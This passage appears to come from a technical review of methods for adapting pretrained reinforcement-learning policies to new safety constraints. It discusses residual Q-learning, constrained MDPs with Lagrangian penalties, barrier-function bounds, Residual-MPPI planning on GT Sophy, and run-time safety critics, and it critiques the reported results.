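The other tasks in the 2023 comparison add preferences rather than constraints, so they have no violation rate. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart for 500 steps, and the add-on reward favors staying near the center of the track. Every policy succeeded in every episode. With the reward-trained prior, customisation reduced the average distance from the center from 0.15 to 0.05, which is as good as training on the full reward. With the imitation prior, it reduced the distance from 0.19 to 0.07.

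In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill while using little energy, and the add-on reward penalizes negative force. Every policy again succeeded. Residual Q-learning reduced the number of negative actions per episode from 42.3 to 37.9, and greedy combination reduced it to 39.5. A policy trained on the full reward averaged 27.9 and earned almost the same basic reward. The residual policy therefore achieved only about 30% of the reduction that full training did. The approximation hurt performance on the new requirement in this task but helped it in the parking task.

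The highway task shows the effect on safety most clearly, although its added reward is for driving in the rightmost lane, not for safety. The car must drive for 40 steps on a three-lane road without a collision, so every failure is a crash. With the reward-trained prior, the average lane position rose from 0.46 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the success rate stayed at 97.2%. With the imitation prior, the average position rose from 0.50 to 0.99, but the success rate fell from 96.0% to 93.0%, meaning the crash rate rose from 4% to 7%.

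Li and colleagues describe performance on the basic tasks as maintained, which seems generous for that last result. When the basic task includes a safety requirement, a three-point loss of success can matter more than anything the add-on reward gains. Their own advice to move known requirements such as collision avoidance into the add-on reward would apply here. (Tree search at run time gave similar lane positions and success rates, over 100 episodes.)

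### Simulated robots

In an appendix, the group reports tests on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The basic task was to move forward. The add-on reward favored sideways movement for the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, and height for the one-legged Hopper. The table gives the average total reward over 200 episodes, with the basic reward in brackets.

| Robot and source of prior | Prior policy | Greedy | Residual | Full reward |
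|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, reward | 5,587 (5,528) | 6,373 (2,529) | 6,913 (3,081) | 6,642 (3,546) |
| Ant, imitation | 5,281 (4,673) | 6,050 (1,962) | 6,760 (3,106) | as above |
| Humanoid, reward | 5,515 (5,473) | 6,210 (4,513) | 6,127 (5,364) | 5,772 (5,403) |
| Humanoid, cloning | 4,849 (4,874) | 9,307 (6,586) | 7,610 (5,207) | as above |
| Hopper, reward | 4,439 (3,218) | 4,662 (3,267) | 4,798 (3,429) | 4,699 (3,242) |
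| Hopper, imitation | 3,828 (2,755) | 4,620 (3,237) | 4,705 (3,336) | as above |

On Ant and Hopper, residual Q-learning earned a higher total reward than the greedy policy from both kinds of prior, and it kept more of the basic reward. On Ant, it still lost 44% of the reward-trained prior's basic reward, compared with 54% for the greedy policy. The full-reward policy also lost 36%, so much of this loss occurs because the sideways reward is large enough to make up for the lost basic reward.

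The results are less favorable on Humanoid, where greedy combination beat residual Q-learning by about 1,700. Li and colleagues attribute this to the cloned prior's lack of diversity. They used that prior because they couldn't find settings that made GAIL work.

A lack of diversity explains why residual Q-learning might do poorly, but not why greedy combination did so well. Its basic reward was higher than that of the cloned policy and every reward-trained Humanoid policy in the table. Its total reward was 61% higher than that of the policy trained directly on the total reward. An optimal policy couldn't be beaten by that much, so the directly trained policy must have been far from optimal. I suspect differences in training contributed as much to this result as the choice of objective.

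The paper identifies the cloned Humanoid as the only case where greedy combination had the higher total. With the reward-trained prior, the greedy average is also higher, by 83, but that difference is too small to count as a win when the standard deviation between greedy episodes was 1,661, compared with 19 for the residual policy. The greedy robot sometimes did very badly, while the residual robot performed almost identically every time, and that consistency may matter more than the average in a safety application.

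### How much the prior policy matters

In the parking task, residual Q-learning had a violation rate of 33.9% when it started from the imitation prior and 3.9% when it started from the reward-trained prior. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the worse prior giving worse information about the basic task. The prior weight also differed, at 0.0611 with the imitation prior and 0.0097 with the reward-trained prior. One step in violation was therefore penalised as much as a drop in log-probability of about 16 with the imitation prior and about 100 with the reward-trained prior. The stronger pull towards the imitation prior could account for some of the extra violations, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

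Customisation also raised the imitation policy's parking success rate from 70.9% to 83.6%. The policy often reached the right area but couldn't stop accurately in the slot. Penalizing contact with the boundaries happened to correct this fault by keeping the car inside the slot once it was close. An add-on reward can thus supply information about the basic task that the prior policy lacks. Greedy combination used the same penalty without raising the success rate, so the extra information wasn't enough by itself.

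A later experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows that a high success rate doesn't guarantee that a prior policy will be useful for customisation. The experiment compared training on a simulated supervisor's emergency stops alone with residual Q-learning that penalised each stop. The residual method did better across several prior policies and simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander. Its advantage was largest when the prior was good and the stops gave little information about the task.

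The paper then tested a prior with which the method should fail, a policy trained from scratch on only the penalty for stops. This policy completed the task in nearly half its episodes, but its action probabilities contained no information about the task beyond what the stops supplied. Residual training left its success rate almost unchanged. A mediocre imitation of a competent driver could be a more useful prior at the same success rate, because its preferences between safe actions would still reflect the driver's goals.

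### Later comparisons that report both rates

There are few follow-up experiments, and none appears to repeat the parking test. *MEReQ* (2024) builds on residual Q-learning to infer the added reward from human interventions, and *Residual-MPPI* customises the policy at run time. The closest recent experiment that reports both success and violation rates is by Wu and colleagues (2026), who adapted four diffusion and flow policies for two-armed robots to safety rules about poking objects, aligning parts and rotating them.

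PACT runs the current policy in simulation, then trains it to shift its actions in the direction that lowers a safety cost. It uses no task reward and tightens the rules gradually. In its ideal form, the new policy is the prior multiplied by exp(−λc), where c is the immediate safety cost of an action and λ is its weight. This formula has no term for later costs or lost basic reward, so it is closer in form to greedy combination than to residual Q-learning.

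The table shows averages over seven simulated tasks. The last column uses the same limits as the parking experiment, applied to each task separately before averaging.

| Policy | Success rate, before and after | Safe rate, before and after | Both, before | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45%, 73% | 41%, 65% | 4–29% | 41–59% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27%, 43% | 32%, 41% | 4–23% | 11–34% |
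| RDT-1B | 56%, 79% | 36%, 62% | 10–32% | 41–59% |
| pi-0.5 | 56%, 81% | 37%, 62% | 10–32% | 43–60% |

For three of the four policies, the ranges for the share of safe successes before and after training don't overlap, so the share certainly rose. These are averages, though, and some individual results were poor. After training, pi-0.5 stacked blocks in 92% of runs but followed the rules in only 30%, so in at least 62% of runs it completed the stack and broke a rule.

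The nature of the tasks probably explains why a method without a task reward raised success so much, and why the greedy form did no harm. Wu and colleagues note that in precise work such as pouring water, a slight misplacement can break a rule and also cause the task to fail. The same correction then improves both safety and success, much as the boundary penalty helped the imitation policy to park. We can't tell from these results what would happen if the safe action made the task harder.

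They also compared training methods on four of the tasks, all starting from the same Diffusion Policy. The average success and safe rates were 58% and 36% before training, 68% and 42% with a version of PPO, and 86% and 71% with PACT. Advantage-weighted regression, which weights actions in the same way as AWAC, collapsed to near-zero success, as did two other methods. Applying PACT's full safety cost at once instead of gradually caused a large drop in performance. Like the high early prior weight in the parking experiment, the gradual schedule gives the policy time to adapt before the new reward takes full effect.

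Neither group measured the share of safe successes directly. Peng and colleagues measured it for robot policies they trained on 8,000 safe demonstrations without an add-on reward. Their best policy, a version of pi-0.5, had a success rate of 31.8% and a violation rate of 17.5%. Based on those two numbers, the share of safe successes could be from 14.3% to 31.8%. The measured share was 29.8%, near the top of the range, because most violations happened in runs that failed. The share will be near the top for a policy that fails by knocking things over and near the bottom for one that fails by stopping short, so the midpoint is not a reliable estimate for either.

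## Penalty weights, violation limits and guarantees

With a penalty of 1 per step, the parking policy trained on the full reward still touched the lines in a quarter of its episodes. Someone who wants to limit this to at most 4% of episodes can either try different penalties until one gives about 4%, or specify the limit and let the training algorithm find the penalty.

A limit of this kind is a constraint, within which the policy earns as much basic reward as it can.

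### What a penalty buys

Let K be the penalty for finishing by the short route in the two-route example, with all weights and temperatures at 1. The customised policy chooses among the three paths in proportion to the exponentials of their summed rewards. These are e^(5−K) for finishing by the short route, 1 for stopping and 20.09 for the long route, so

violation rate = e^(5−K) / ( e^(5−K) + 21.09 )

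| Penalty K | Violation rate | Success rate | Success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | 99.4% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 97.6% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Raising K from 0 to 5 lowers violations by 83 points and success by 4 points. Raising it further changes both very little. The success rate never falls below 95.26%, because the long route has 20.09 of the remaining 21.09 units of weight.

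A finite penalty never reduces the violation rate to zero, because it leaves the Q-values of violating actions finite, and a soft policy gives some probability to every action with a finite Q-value. Once violations are rare, cutting them by a factor of ten takes about 2.3 more units of penalty. A rate of 1% requires K = 6.55, and a rate of 0.1% requires K = 8.86. Lowering the temperature is more effective. With K = 10, ω′ = 1 and α̂ = 0.5, the policy breaks the rule about once in 9 million episodes.

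Getting to exactly zero violations requires removing the forbidden action or making its penalty infinite. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that tracks the cost so far and gives a reward of minus infinity once the constraint is violated. If outcomes are random and every available action carries some risk of a violation, all the actions have a value of minus infinity, and the agent can't tell a small risk from a large one.

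### Limits on violations

The standard way to state a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It is an MDP with one or more cost functions c(s, a), each with a limit d. The policy should

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c ] ≤ d

For the parking car, c would be 1 for every step in breach, the negative of the add-on reward.

This is a limit on expected cost, not on the violation rate. Without discounting, a limit of 0.04 breached steps per episode keeps the violation rate at or below 4%, since an episode with a breach has at least one breached step. With discounting, the violation rate can exceed 4%. At γ = 0.99, a breach at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so a policy whose breaches all come that late could breach in 10.9% of episodes and still meet the limit.

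Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the probability of reaching any unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They argue that this probability can't be written as a sum of costs, which is true for the original states. It can be if the state also records whether a violation has happened, because a cost can then be assigned to only the first violation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) similarly adds the cost so far to the state. Its method can limit the probability of exceeding a given cost, or the average cost in the worst cases.

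When the basic reward is unknown, closeness to the prior policy can stand in for it, as in PACT. In the two-route example, the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the prior at a given violation rate is the prior with the violating path's probability scaled down. Every row of the table above describes such a policy. Limiting violations to 10% requires a divergence of 1.56 and leaves a success rate of 95.7%.

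### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

Most methods for CMDPs use the Lagrangian, which turns the limit back into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ · ( V_c(π) − d )

V_r and V_c are the policy's expected reward and expected cost, and λ, the multiplier, is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

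1. Train the policy on r − λc.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η · (measured cost − d), or with zero if that is negative.

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes. Here are the first rounds for the two-route example, with a limit of 10% and η = 5.

| Round | Penalty λ | Violation rate |
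|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 87.6% |
| 1 | 3.88 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 4.01 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 10.7% |
| Eventually | 4.15 | 10.0% |

With η = 10, the penalty jumps to 7.76 in the first round, and the violation rate drops to 0.3%. The penalty then takes several rounds to come back down, during which the policy loses basic reward unnecessarily.

The third step uses only the measured cost and the limit, so a team could run it on top of residual Q-learning without knowing r. The residual Q-function would, however, have to adapt as the penalty changes.

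In practice, programs usually change λ before the policy has fully adapted to the previous value, so λ keeps rising after it is high enough. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows a run in which λ passed the critical value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy changed its behavior only after about 390,000. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) notes that multipliers tend to oscillate and that results depend on the starting value.

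Papadopoulos and Vouros assume a known task reward and a demonstrator that follows unknown safety rules. They maximise the task reward while limiting how far the policy diverges from the demonstrator, and learn the multiplier for that limit.

### When no fixed penalty gives the right policy

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best reward under a set of limits equals the value found by maximizing the Lagrangian over policies, then minimizing the result over the multipliers (the penalty weights). This holds approximately for sufficiently rich parametrized policies. The theorem is about the value of the best policy. Finding that policy can be harder, and the right penalty does not always solve the constrained problem.

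In the two-route example without the entropy bonus, if violations are allowed in 30% of episodes, the best plan takes the short route in 30% of episodes and the long route in the rest, for an average basic reward of 3.6. The optimal policy always breaks the rule if the penalty is below 2 and never breaks it if the penalty is above 2. At exactly 2, both routes are worth 3, so every mixture of them is equally good. The theorem correctly gives a value of 3.6 and a multiplier of 2, but training with that multiplier doesn't favor breaking the rule in 30% of episodes over breaking it in all of them.

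In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a middle region. With almost any fixed penalty weights, the optimal policy either stays in one outer region forever or spends half its time in the middle. When both weights are 1, every policy is optimal.

Their solution gives the policy the current multipliers as an input and keeps updating them after training, while the agent is operating. When the agent has neglected a region, that region's multiplier rises until the policy sends the agent there. They prove that if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits with a margin, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its target.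 In a simulation with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

However, the policy at any one moment may be far from meeting the limits. The same is true of ordinary Lagrangian training, so a team can't stop such a run at an arbitrary point and assume the final policy complies. A guarantee about averages is also weak for many safety purposes, because a car that breaks the rule for a week and then drives perfectly for a month might satisfy it.

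Soft policies largely avoid this problem because the entropy bonus ensures that the penalized objective has a single solution. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the ordinary update is enough in that case. At temperature 1, a penalty of 2.80 produces a violation rate of exactly 30%.

The equality can also fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible transition probabilities in which the best penalized value differs from the best constrained value. A robot that must stay within its limit for any load it might carry faces this kind of problem.

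### How large a penalty is enough

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask how bad an unsafe ending must be for the optimal policy to minimise the chance of reaching it, whatever the task rewards. They consider tasks without discounting in which a violation ends the episode. Their answer is that the reward for an unsafe ending should be below

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C }

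R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that is sure to end it. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. The paper takes C to be 1 for deterministic tasks, and C approaches 0 as outcomes become more random. Longer or less predictable tasks therefore need a larger penalty.

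In the two-route example, rewards range from 0 to 5 and D is 2, so the unsafe ending must be worth less than −10, which means K > 15. An ordinary optimal policy already prefers the long route at K > 2, and at K > 5 it refuses to break the rule even if it starts on the short one. The formula asks for more because it has to cover every possible task with rewards in that range. The paper also claims that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy, but this example contradicts that, and so do some versions of the paper's own four-state example. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, not the smallest one. (A soft policy would still break the rule about once in 464,000 episodes at K = 15.)

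Computing D and C for a real task is impractical, so the group's algorithm sets the penalty using the difference between the lowest and highest value estimates seen so far. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting any hazard, and averaged the results over ten runs. Two standard constrained methods, both with a cost limit of zero, still failed relatively often. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered reward somewhat.

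Choosing an enormous penalty can also slow learning, as larger penalties did in a small grid task. The method doesn't transfer directly to the parking car, which can touch a line and keep driving.

### Violations and suboptimality

Real policies are never exactly optimal, and a bound in Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, covers this case. They learn a set of skills from the preferences of many people who want different things but agree about safety. A higher-level policy then chooses among the skills to do a new task. Suppose each violation costs K, each skill's expected return is at most δ below the best possible, and an episode uses at most m skills. They state that

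expected violations per episode ≤ m · δ/K

The δ/K bound on violations ignores any task reward that a violation brings. It assumes that every violation lowers the return by at least K, so a policy with a shortfall of δ can commit at most δ/K violations. In the two-route example with K = 10, the best return is 3, and a policy that always finishes by the short route gets −5. Its shortfall is 8, so the bound is 0.8 violations per episode, but the policy commits one in every episode.

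Subtracting the extra basic reward earned by a violation from the penalty K corrects the bound. The short route earns 2 more basic reward than the long one, so each violation lowers the return by only K − 2 = 8, and a shortfall of 8 gives the correct limit of 8/8 = 1. The corrected bound holds but is loose. At K = 10, the soft policy's return falls short by 0.145, mostly because the policy sometimes stops. The bound therefore allows a violation rate of up to 0.145/8 ≈ 1.8%, while the actual rate is 0.03%.

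The number of skills also matters. Lin and Brown let the higher-level policy switch skills at every step, so m can be as large as the number of steps. The shortfall must also stay below δ from every state where the policy switches skills, but a skill may perform much worse in states that were rare in its training.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Across six simulated tasks, the two versions of their method had 2% and 3% as many violations as a policy trained on the task reward alone. Their average task scores were 0.92 and 0.93, where 1 is the score of a method with access to the true safety reward. Training on an equally weighted sum of the task reward and a reward learned from the same preferences gave 5% as many violations as the task-only policy and a score of 0.82. Other weights often produced either high task reward with many violations or low task reward with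 few violations.

### A bound from a barrier function

Majumdar and colleagues bound the probability of a violation without using rewards. They use a barrier function B, which assigns a non-negative number to each state. B must be at most η at the start, be at least ν in every unsafe state, and rise by no more than c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most (η + cT)/ν. For example, with η = 0.01, c = 0.0004, ν = 1 and T = 100, it is at most 5%.

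Their algorithm learns B from the robot's experience and replaces actions that would violate it. On seven simulated tasks, the safety probabilities it guaranteed ranged from 0.572 to 0.972. Behavior in tests was often far safer than these guarantees implied. For a four-legged robot that had to keep its body above a set height, the guaranteed probability was 0.729, but the average cost in tests was zero. The best of four Lagrangian methods had an average cost of 50 on that task and earned less than a quarter of the reward.

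The barrier method lost its advantage on an easier task, in which a car had to climb a hill. Its average cost was 18.2, compared with 12.0 and 12.8 for the two Lagrangian methods that earned similar rewards. The other two methods had no violations but earned almost no reward.

The guarantees hold only if the estimate of c is correct. The theorem needs the largest value over states, but the paper's printed formula takes the smallest, so the guarantees depend on the code not having the same error. Training was also unsafe, with 105,113 violations on the four-legged robot.

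### Combining existing policies under a limit

Generalised policy improvement, which picks the action with the highest value under any existing policy, doesn't by itself respect a limit. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, add one. Successor features give each existing policy's expected reward and expected cost on the new task, and the agent chooses

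the a that maximises max over i of Q_r^πᵢ(s, a) − λ · Q_c^πᵢ(s, a)

The method estimates the penalty weight λ without training a policy on the new task. Starting with λ at zero, it finds the existing policy with the best penalized value, raises λ if that policy exceeds the limit, lowers it otherwise, and repeats with shrinking steps. The printed update rule uses the reward's value where it should use the constraint's. With that correction, the procedure converges to the correct λ for mixtures of the existing policies, provided that some mixture meets the limit.

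That multiplier can be wrong for the full problem. In the two-route example, suppose one existing policy always finishes by the short route and the other always stops there. With a limit of 30%, the estimate is 5, but the true multiplier is 2. Using the estimate, the agent always takes the long route and earns 3, when it could have earned 3.6 within the limit. The group's error bound multiplies any error in λ by 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 in their grid task.

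They tested the method on three sets of simulated tasks, with ten runs each:

| Setting | Training tasks | Steps per task | Hazards | Limit on expected discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with four rooms | 128 | 20,000 | Traps costing 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| Two-jointed arm | 4 | 100,000 | Six circles costing 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robot in a room | 4 | 200,000 | Two traps costing 1 on entry | 0.001 |

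Feng and colleagues report the results as curves. Their method generally had the fewest failures, and its rewards rose over successive tasks. In the grid, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, and re-estimating it less often led to more failures. Failures almost stopped when they switched off random exploration after task 64, so exploration had caused most of the earlier ones.

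The comparison with methods that learn each task from scratch is less informative because each task allowed only 100,000 steps, and one of those methods needed about 350,000 to learn a safe policy for the arm. The proposed method requires a finite set of actions and observed task rewards, so a team that has only the prior policy can't use it.

### Constrained fine-tuning of robot policies

Since 2025, several groups have applied limits to vision-language-action models, large pretrained policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA as a CMDP in which each type of safety cost has its own limit. SafeVLA's training also provokes unsafe behavior so that the policy can learn to avoid it.

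*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticizes Lagrangian fine-tuning because it often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It instead uses a critic that estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training maximizes the task reward when the robot can do so and teaches recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the images for safety, so nobody has to label costs by hand. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced the cumulative safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

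Those figures suggest SafeVLA's trade-off between safety and success was not the best available. But the 57% improvement is in cumulative cost, and the violation rate may have improved by a different amount.

*SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained objective but gets the costs from a video model. The model predicts what the camera would see after a sequence of actions and the resulting safety cost, and the robot policy trains on those predictions. This could avoid many real violations during training if the predictions are accurate in dangerous situations.

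All of these methods change the policy's probabilities in training and then rely on the trained policy to act safely. *VLSA* (2025) argues that safety learned this way remains a soft objective and that nothing enforces a boundary once the robot is running. It therefore leaves the policy unchanged and adds a layer that applies explicit constraints to the policy's actions at run time.

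## Changing behaviour at run time without retraining

A team can also leave the prior policy unchanged and have a separate program decide, before each action, whether to depart from it. The program may plan several steps ahead, with log π as part of the score, or correct one action at a time.

### Tree search with residual values

The tree-search version of residual Q-learning that Li and colleagues describe works for tasks with a finite set of actions and a model that predicts the next state. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible futures. Each node is a state, and for every action there the program stores an estimate of the residual Q-function Q_R and a count of visits. It then repeats four steps:

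1. Selection: starting from the present state, the program moves down the tree, sampling actions in proportion to exp((Q_R + ω′ log π)/α̂). It makes a small share of choices uniformly at random, and this share shrinks as visits accumulate.
2. Expansion: when the program reaches a state with an untried action, it tries that action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Roll-out: from the new state, the program simulates the prior policy and adds up the discounted add-on reward.
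4. Backup: the program works back to the root. The newest action gets a Q_R of r_R plus γ times the roll-out total. Each earlier action gets r_R + γ · α̂ log Σ exp((Q_R + ω′ log π)/α̂), with the sum taken at the state that followed it.

The roll-out estimate is biased because it assumes that the agent will keep following the prior policy, but the agent will actually follow the customised one. In the two-route example, a roll-out after L gives −9.93 on average. Once the tree contains both actions on the short route, the backup gives the correct value of −5. When α̂ equals ω′, the roll-out is never too high on average. The customised policy could always copy the prior without any divergence penalty, so its true residual value is at least what the prior would collect.

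The bias shrinks as the tree reaches the end of the task, but that can take many iterations. In the highway test, the car had five actions, and the program ran 150 iterations to a depth of six steps before each move. The first three levels of such a tree alone have 155 nodes, so many of the values must have depended on roll-outs.

With the search starting from the reward-trained prior, the car still drove without a crash in 98 of 100 episodes and kept almost entirely to the right-hand lane. The success rates of the prior policy (97.22%) and the retrained policy (97.19%) were slightly lower, but 100 episodes are too few to show that the search was safer. With the search starting from the imitation prior, the car crashed in three of 100 episodes, compared with 7% of episodes for the retrained policy. A policy with a 7% crash rate would, by chance, crash three times or fewer in 100 episodes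 about one time in 14.

This was also a best case, because the program planned with the simulator's true dynamics. The added requirement was only a lane preference, so the test gives little evidence of how well the search enforces a safety limit.

### Planning with continuous actions

A tree can't branch on every possible steering angle. *Residual-MPPI* instead adapts model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which samples whole sequences of actions and averages them. At each step, the planner does the following:

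1. It simulates the prior policy's most likely actions for T steps, using a model of the dynamics. This gives a starting plan.
2. It makes many copies of the plan and adds random noise to the actions in each.
3. It simulates each copy and adds up γᵗ · (r_R + ω′ log π) along the way, with a small correction for how it drew the noise.
4. It weights each copy in proportion to exp(score/λ), where λ is a temperature, and adds the weighted average of the noise to the plan.
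5. It carries out the first action, observes the real next state and plans again.

The log π term does more than keep the plan close to the prior policy. For a soft prior with deterministic transitions and no discount, rearranging the soft Bellman equation and adding up over T steps gives

Σ α log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) − V(s₀)

V(s₀) is the same for every plan, so the sum ranks plans by the basic reward they earn and the basic reward still available from where they end. This lets a planner that looks ahead for one second use what the prior policy learned about the rest of the track.

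The score doesn't include add-on penalties after step T, or the basic reward the agent will later give up to avoid them. In the two-route example, a one-step horizon includes no penalty at the start, so the planner acts just like the greedy combination and succeeds in 12.4% of episodes. With a two-step horizon, the scores are exact and the planner succeeds in 95.3% of episodes.

### Which parts of the score matter

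The MuJoCo experiments compared the planner with several variants across 500 episodes per robot. One variant drops log π from the score but still samples around the prior's actions. Two others use information that a team would often lack. One uses the basic reward, and the other uses both the basic reward and the prior's value function for the final state. The last column shows results for residual soft actor-critic after 4 million training steps. All figures are average total rewards.

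| Robot | Prior policy | Residual-MPPI | Without log π | With basic reward | With basic reward and value | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1,001 | 1,936 | 1,940 | 1,850 | 1,761 | 2,185 |
| Swimmer | −245 | −60 | −59 | −149 | −206 | −11 |
| Hopper | 7,253 | 7,363 | 7,367 | 6,121 | 7,244 | 7,683 |
| Ant | 6,334 | 6,847 | 6,104 | 5,161 | 6,437 | 6,963 |

Dropping log π made almost no difference on three of the four robots. On Half Cheetah and Hopper, this was because the prior weight was very small. A difference of 1 in log-probability changed a plan's weight by 0.2% on Half Cheetah and 2% on Hopper, compared with a factor of 7 on Ant. These two robots stayed close to the prior policy mostly because the sampling noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005 to 0.02, whereas the theory behind MPPI assumes broad noise. On Ant, the add-on reward favored sideways movement,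 which competes with moving forward, and the version without log π scored below the unmodified prior.

The variant with the basic reward did worse than Residual-MPPI on every robot, even though it used more information about the task. It planned only two to eight steps ahead and had no estimate of what came afterwards. The lower results of the variant with the value function are harder to explain, because by the equation above its score should rank plans the same way log π does. Errors in the learned value function or the choice of settings are probably responsible. *Residual-MPPI* attributes the results to the old value function leaving out the add-on reward, but log π leaves it out too.

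Retraining gave the highest total reward on all four robots, but on Swimmer it did so by making the robot stop swimming. This avoided the penalty for bending a joint and cut the basic reward from 346 to about −2. The planner kept a basic reward of 276 because its actions stayed close to the prior's.

Staying this close to the prior limits planning when the prior is far from meeting the new requirement. With an imitation prior on Half Cheetah, planning raised the total reward from −971 to −415, while retraining raised it to 2,112.

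### A racing policy that cuts corners

The largest test used GT Sophy 1.0, a policy that beat the world's best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. It often drives over the grass at corners, which works in the game but would be dangerous on a real track. The add-on reward penalized leaving the course. The researchers had GT Sophy's policy network but not its value function, and they trained a dynamics model on about 2,000 laps. For the "fine-tuned" row, they added about 100 laps driven by the planner.

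| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Off-course steps per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.77 | 93.13 |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.34 | 9.03 |
| Residual-MPPI, fine-tuned model | 122.93 | 4.43 |
| Residual soft actor-critic, 80,000 laps | 130.00 | 0.87 |

With the fine-tuned model, the planner reduced off-course steps by 95% and added about five seconds to the lap. The version without log π and the version with the basic reward both left the track at the first corner and never finished a lap. Residual soft actor-critic also failed to finish with only 2,000 laps of training.

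The policy trained for 80,000 laps left the course least often. *Residual-MPPI* describes it as too conservative, but a team that cares more about staying on the road than saving seven seconds might prefer it.

These are counts of off-course steps, which can fall sharply while the share of laps with a violation stays high. The fine-tuned planner averaged 4.43 off-course steps per lap over 30 laps, with a standard deviation of 2.39, so at least three-quarters of the laps must have included a violation. The violations were small, mostly slight contact with the edge of the course.

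### What planning costs

The planner has to finish its calculations before the next action is due. In the racing game, it had a tenth of a second to do this. In that time it simulated 500 sequences of 15 steps each, looking 1.5 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead meant trying fewer sequences.

A longer horizon isn't always better, because the model's errors accumulate from step to step. In some of the MuJoCo tasks, performance fell when the horizon was too long. Training the racing model to predict five steps in a row instead of one reduced this problem. Off-course steps fell from 13.2 to 9.0 per lap before fine-tuning, and from 7.1 to 4.4 after it.

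The model is also least accurate on the lines the car takes through corners under the new requirement, because its training data come from the prior policy, which takes different lines. That is why 100 laps of the planner's own driving helped, although a team would have to collect those laps with the less accurate model.

One test made the model inaccurate by switching the car to softer tires without retraining anything. GT Sophy's off-course steps rose from 93 to 132 per lap. The planner had 8.3 off-course steps per lap with the original model and 3.9 with the fine-tuned one, about the same as before the switch. Replanning from the real state at every step corrects small errors before they build up. But if the model wrongly predicted that a dangerous action was safe, the planner would choose that action.

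### Checking one action at a time

Checking only the action that the policy is about to take needs less computation. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) adds such a check to a frozen task policy. If the proposed action doesn't move the robot towards the nearest obstacle, the robot carries it out. If the estimated collision risk is moderate, the program searches for a similar action and accepts it only if it lowers the risk by a set margin. When the robot is very close to an obstacle and the risk is high, a separate recovery policy takes over.

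The risk estimates come from a critic trained on recordings of mixed behavior, including deliberate collisions, because a competent policy rarely produces examples of danger.

In a simulated maze, the check lowered the collision rate from 58.7% to 29.0%, while the success rate stayed at 94%. The share of episodes that succeeded without a collision, which the parking experiment didn't report, rose from 41.3% to 70.3%. In a larger maze, that share rose from 34.0% to 53.7%. A simpler method, which hands over to a recovery policy at a single risk threshold, did slightly worse there than no check. On a task where a robot arm moves an object past a wall, the check raised the number of runs without a collision from 9 to 130 out of 150, and the success rate from 90.0% to 95.3%.

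A check on single actions can still fail in the same way as the greedy combination. In the two-route example, a program that blocks only action a lets the agent take L, after which it can only stop. The agent never breaks the rule, but it succeeds in only 11.9% of episodes. Whether the program blocks L depends on what its risk estimate assumes about later actions. If the estimate assumes that the prior policy will continue unchecked, L looks dangerous and the agent takes the long route. Chen and Nan update their critic on the assumption that the check will also operate at the next step, which makes L look safe.

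### Blending a task policy with a safe policy

Instead of replacing an action, a program can mix it with the action of a second policy whose only purpose is safety. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use the mixture

(1 − λ) · task action + λ · safe action

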